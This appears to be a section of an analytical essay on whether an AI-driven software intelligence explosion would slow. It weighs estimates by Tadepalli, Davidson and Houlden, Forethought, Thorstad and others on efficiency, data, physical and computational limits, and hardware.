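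*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If AI can do half the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, as Tadepalli assumes, even unlimited AI labour raises total research to only 5.9 times what people would do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370 times. But being able to do more tasks does not help much if the available compute can run only a few AI researchers, because they have to be spread across more tasks.

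In Tadepalli's calibration, each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency 1.07 times, barely above the break-even value of 1. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, which is based on the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and on an assumption about how much of research consists of long tasks. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, and efficiency was the weaker condition in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Better data on efficiency alone would remove nearly half of the uncertainty. The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it is not a test of the 32-fold ceiling.

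### How much efficiency is left?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after AI first automates AI research. They equate these gains with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, since the effective compute behind AI training had been growing about tenfold a year.

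One estimate of the room for improvement uses the human brain as a benchmark. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. If training the first AI to automate AI research took 10²⁸ operations, matching human learning efficiency would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10,000. The estimate allows for a factor between 100 and 1 million.

They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible, and multiply seven guesses:

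| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best human abilities | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

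Together these give 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure from 14 to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap.

Multiplying the seven guesses also multiplies their errors, so if each were three times too high, the total would be about 2,200 times too high. The largest guess, for more data, assumes that a rule for training language models also applies to the brain, which has about 100,000 connections for every piece of data it receives. The biggest historical gain Davidson and Houlden mention is a hundredfold in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. They call the distance to the limit a "massive remaining uncertainty".

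Progress could slow long before it reaches the limit. Davidson and Houlden use r for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, so progress accelerates only while r is above 1. They started with an estimate of 1.4, based on computer vision data, and adjusted it five times, going as high as 4 before settling on 1.2. In their model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress slows from then on. Over the full range of inputs, they find about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. Their model assumes ρ = 0, so it has no ceiling on the pace of progress.

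On fixed hardware, better algorithms could also stop adding capability. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals the training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and the algorithmic quality A. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If hardware were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that suit that hardware.

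### Data and signals from outside

A system also needs data to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the amount of data matters less than it seems, because better software needs less data to reach the same capability. Quality is a harder problem, because developers now improve their data using human experts and human-written software, and neither can supply examples better than the best human work. New methods also start without the textbooks, tutorials and code from which AI learned the old ones. Forethought expects both problems to slow an intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

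The argument that progress would still accelerate depends on every step being slowed by the same factor. If successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months and still get shorter. But if the slowdown factor doubled at each step, from 2 to 4 to 8, every step would take 24 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons for expecting a constant factor, but no measurements.

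A system that learned only from its own output would face a stricter limit. According to Chen and colleagues, Hector Zenil has shown that self-training of the kind used for language models cannot bring unbounded improvement unless outside signals keep arriving or the system can build symbolic models. Self-training can lose information. Suppose a model has learned a fact that appears in one of every 1,000 examples, and its successor learns only from 1,000 examples that the model generates. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case no later generation can recover it without outside help.

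Zenil's result rules out endless improvement by a system that trains only on its own output, but it leaves open a large finite gain, or improvement by a system that keeps receiving new information. Chen and colleagues count the results of running code, which any coding agent can obtain, as an outside signal. They describe a system called A-Evolve-Training that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human help. Its internal score reached record highs while its results on an external test did not improve. The system detected this and began to treat high internal scores as a warning. Nobody has yet worked out how much outside signal a system needs to keep improving.

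### Limits of principle

Physics limits how much computation a given supply of energy can support. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

Present chips are nowhere near Landauer's limit. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation uses enough energy to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. A program could also reach the same answer with fewer erasures, and in principle a reversible computer could avoid most of them. On fixed hardware, the chip's speed and power consumption will constrain a system long before Landauer's limit does.

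Yampolskiy collects many other limits, some of which forbid less than they seem to:

- Some tasks have a best possible solution. Computers have solved checkers, so no program can play it better than perfectly. The grid program would reach a similar limit once its only forecasting errors came from changes in demand that nothing could predict.
- No program can solve certain problems at all, such as deciding for every program whether it will halt. Chen and colleagues cite a related proof that a finite series of internal rewrites cannot lift a system out of its computational class. This still allows it to become much faster at problems that it can already solve.
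- If P is not equal to NP, which nobody has proved, some problems have no method that stays fast on every large case. A better program may still solve most of the cases that arise in practice, or find good approximate answers.
- Rice's theorem rules out a test that could examine any program and decide whether it has a given kind of behaviour, such as high intelligence. An engineer can still test or prove something about one particular design.

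Yampolskiy also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that the information in a self-improving program grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rewrites. Anyone who has the first program and the number n can recreate version n by running the process, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. After a million rewrites, the program has gained at most about 20 bits, plus a fixed constant. But this measure of information doesn't account for computing time. A table of the first million prime numbers contains little information by this measure, because a short program can generate it, yet it can save another program a lot of computation. The limit no longer applies once the system takes in data from outside.

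Yampolskiy's own attempt at an impossibility proof is weaker. He supposes that a program cannot solve some problem, and then rewrites itself so that it can. Since the rewriting could count as part of the solution, the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. This shows only that a program can already do whatever its successors can, if we ignore how long it takes. It does not rule out gains in speed, since a program that would need a century to solve a problem can still take a year to write another that solves it in a day.

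### Thorstad's case for a slowdown

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth in machine intelligence is likely to slow for reasons more ordinary than absolute limits. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In a process with many parts, the part that is hardest to improve holds back the whole. Energy and materials run short. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement at tasks such as chess and weather prediction. Thorstad concludes that the claim of a sustained intelligence explosion needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

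One answer is that harder ideas do not have to slow progress if research effort grows fast enough. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring researchers. In a software explosion, progress would supply the extra researchers, and Davidson and Houlden's r already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The evidence from chess also depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

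These answers show that an explosion is possible, not that it is likely. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Past gains in AI software also came while companies were adding chips, staff and data, so they are an uncertain guide to how much software could improve with hardware fixed. The central estimates of r that Tadepalli collects run from about 0.8 to 4, spanning the threshold. Thorstad is probably right that growth must slow eventually, but several years' worth of progress could happen in a single year before it does.

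### Raising the ceiling with more hardware

A system that can buy or build hardware can raise its ceiling. In the production function, the highest possible pace is proportional to the compute for experiments, so doubling that compute raises the ceiling from 32-fold to 64-fold.

In Cunningham and colleagues' larger model, more capable AI brings in revenue, which buys chips and data that make AI more capable still. The strength of these economic loops adds to that of the software loop. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, economic loops with a combined strength above 0.44 are enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Nobody has good estimates of the economic loops' strength, partly because AI companies pay for much of their hardware with investors' money instead of revenue.

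Hardware also takes years to build, and local opposition can stop a project. It contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026. If software were advancing at 32 times today's pace, it would make 64 years' worth of progress at today's rate during two years of construction, provided that the ideas did not run out. But if software were already close to its limits, further improvement would have to wait for the new data centres to open.
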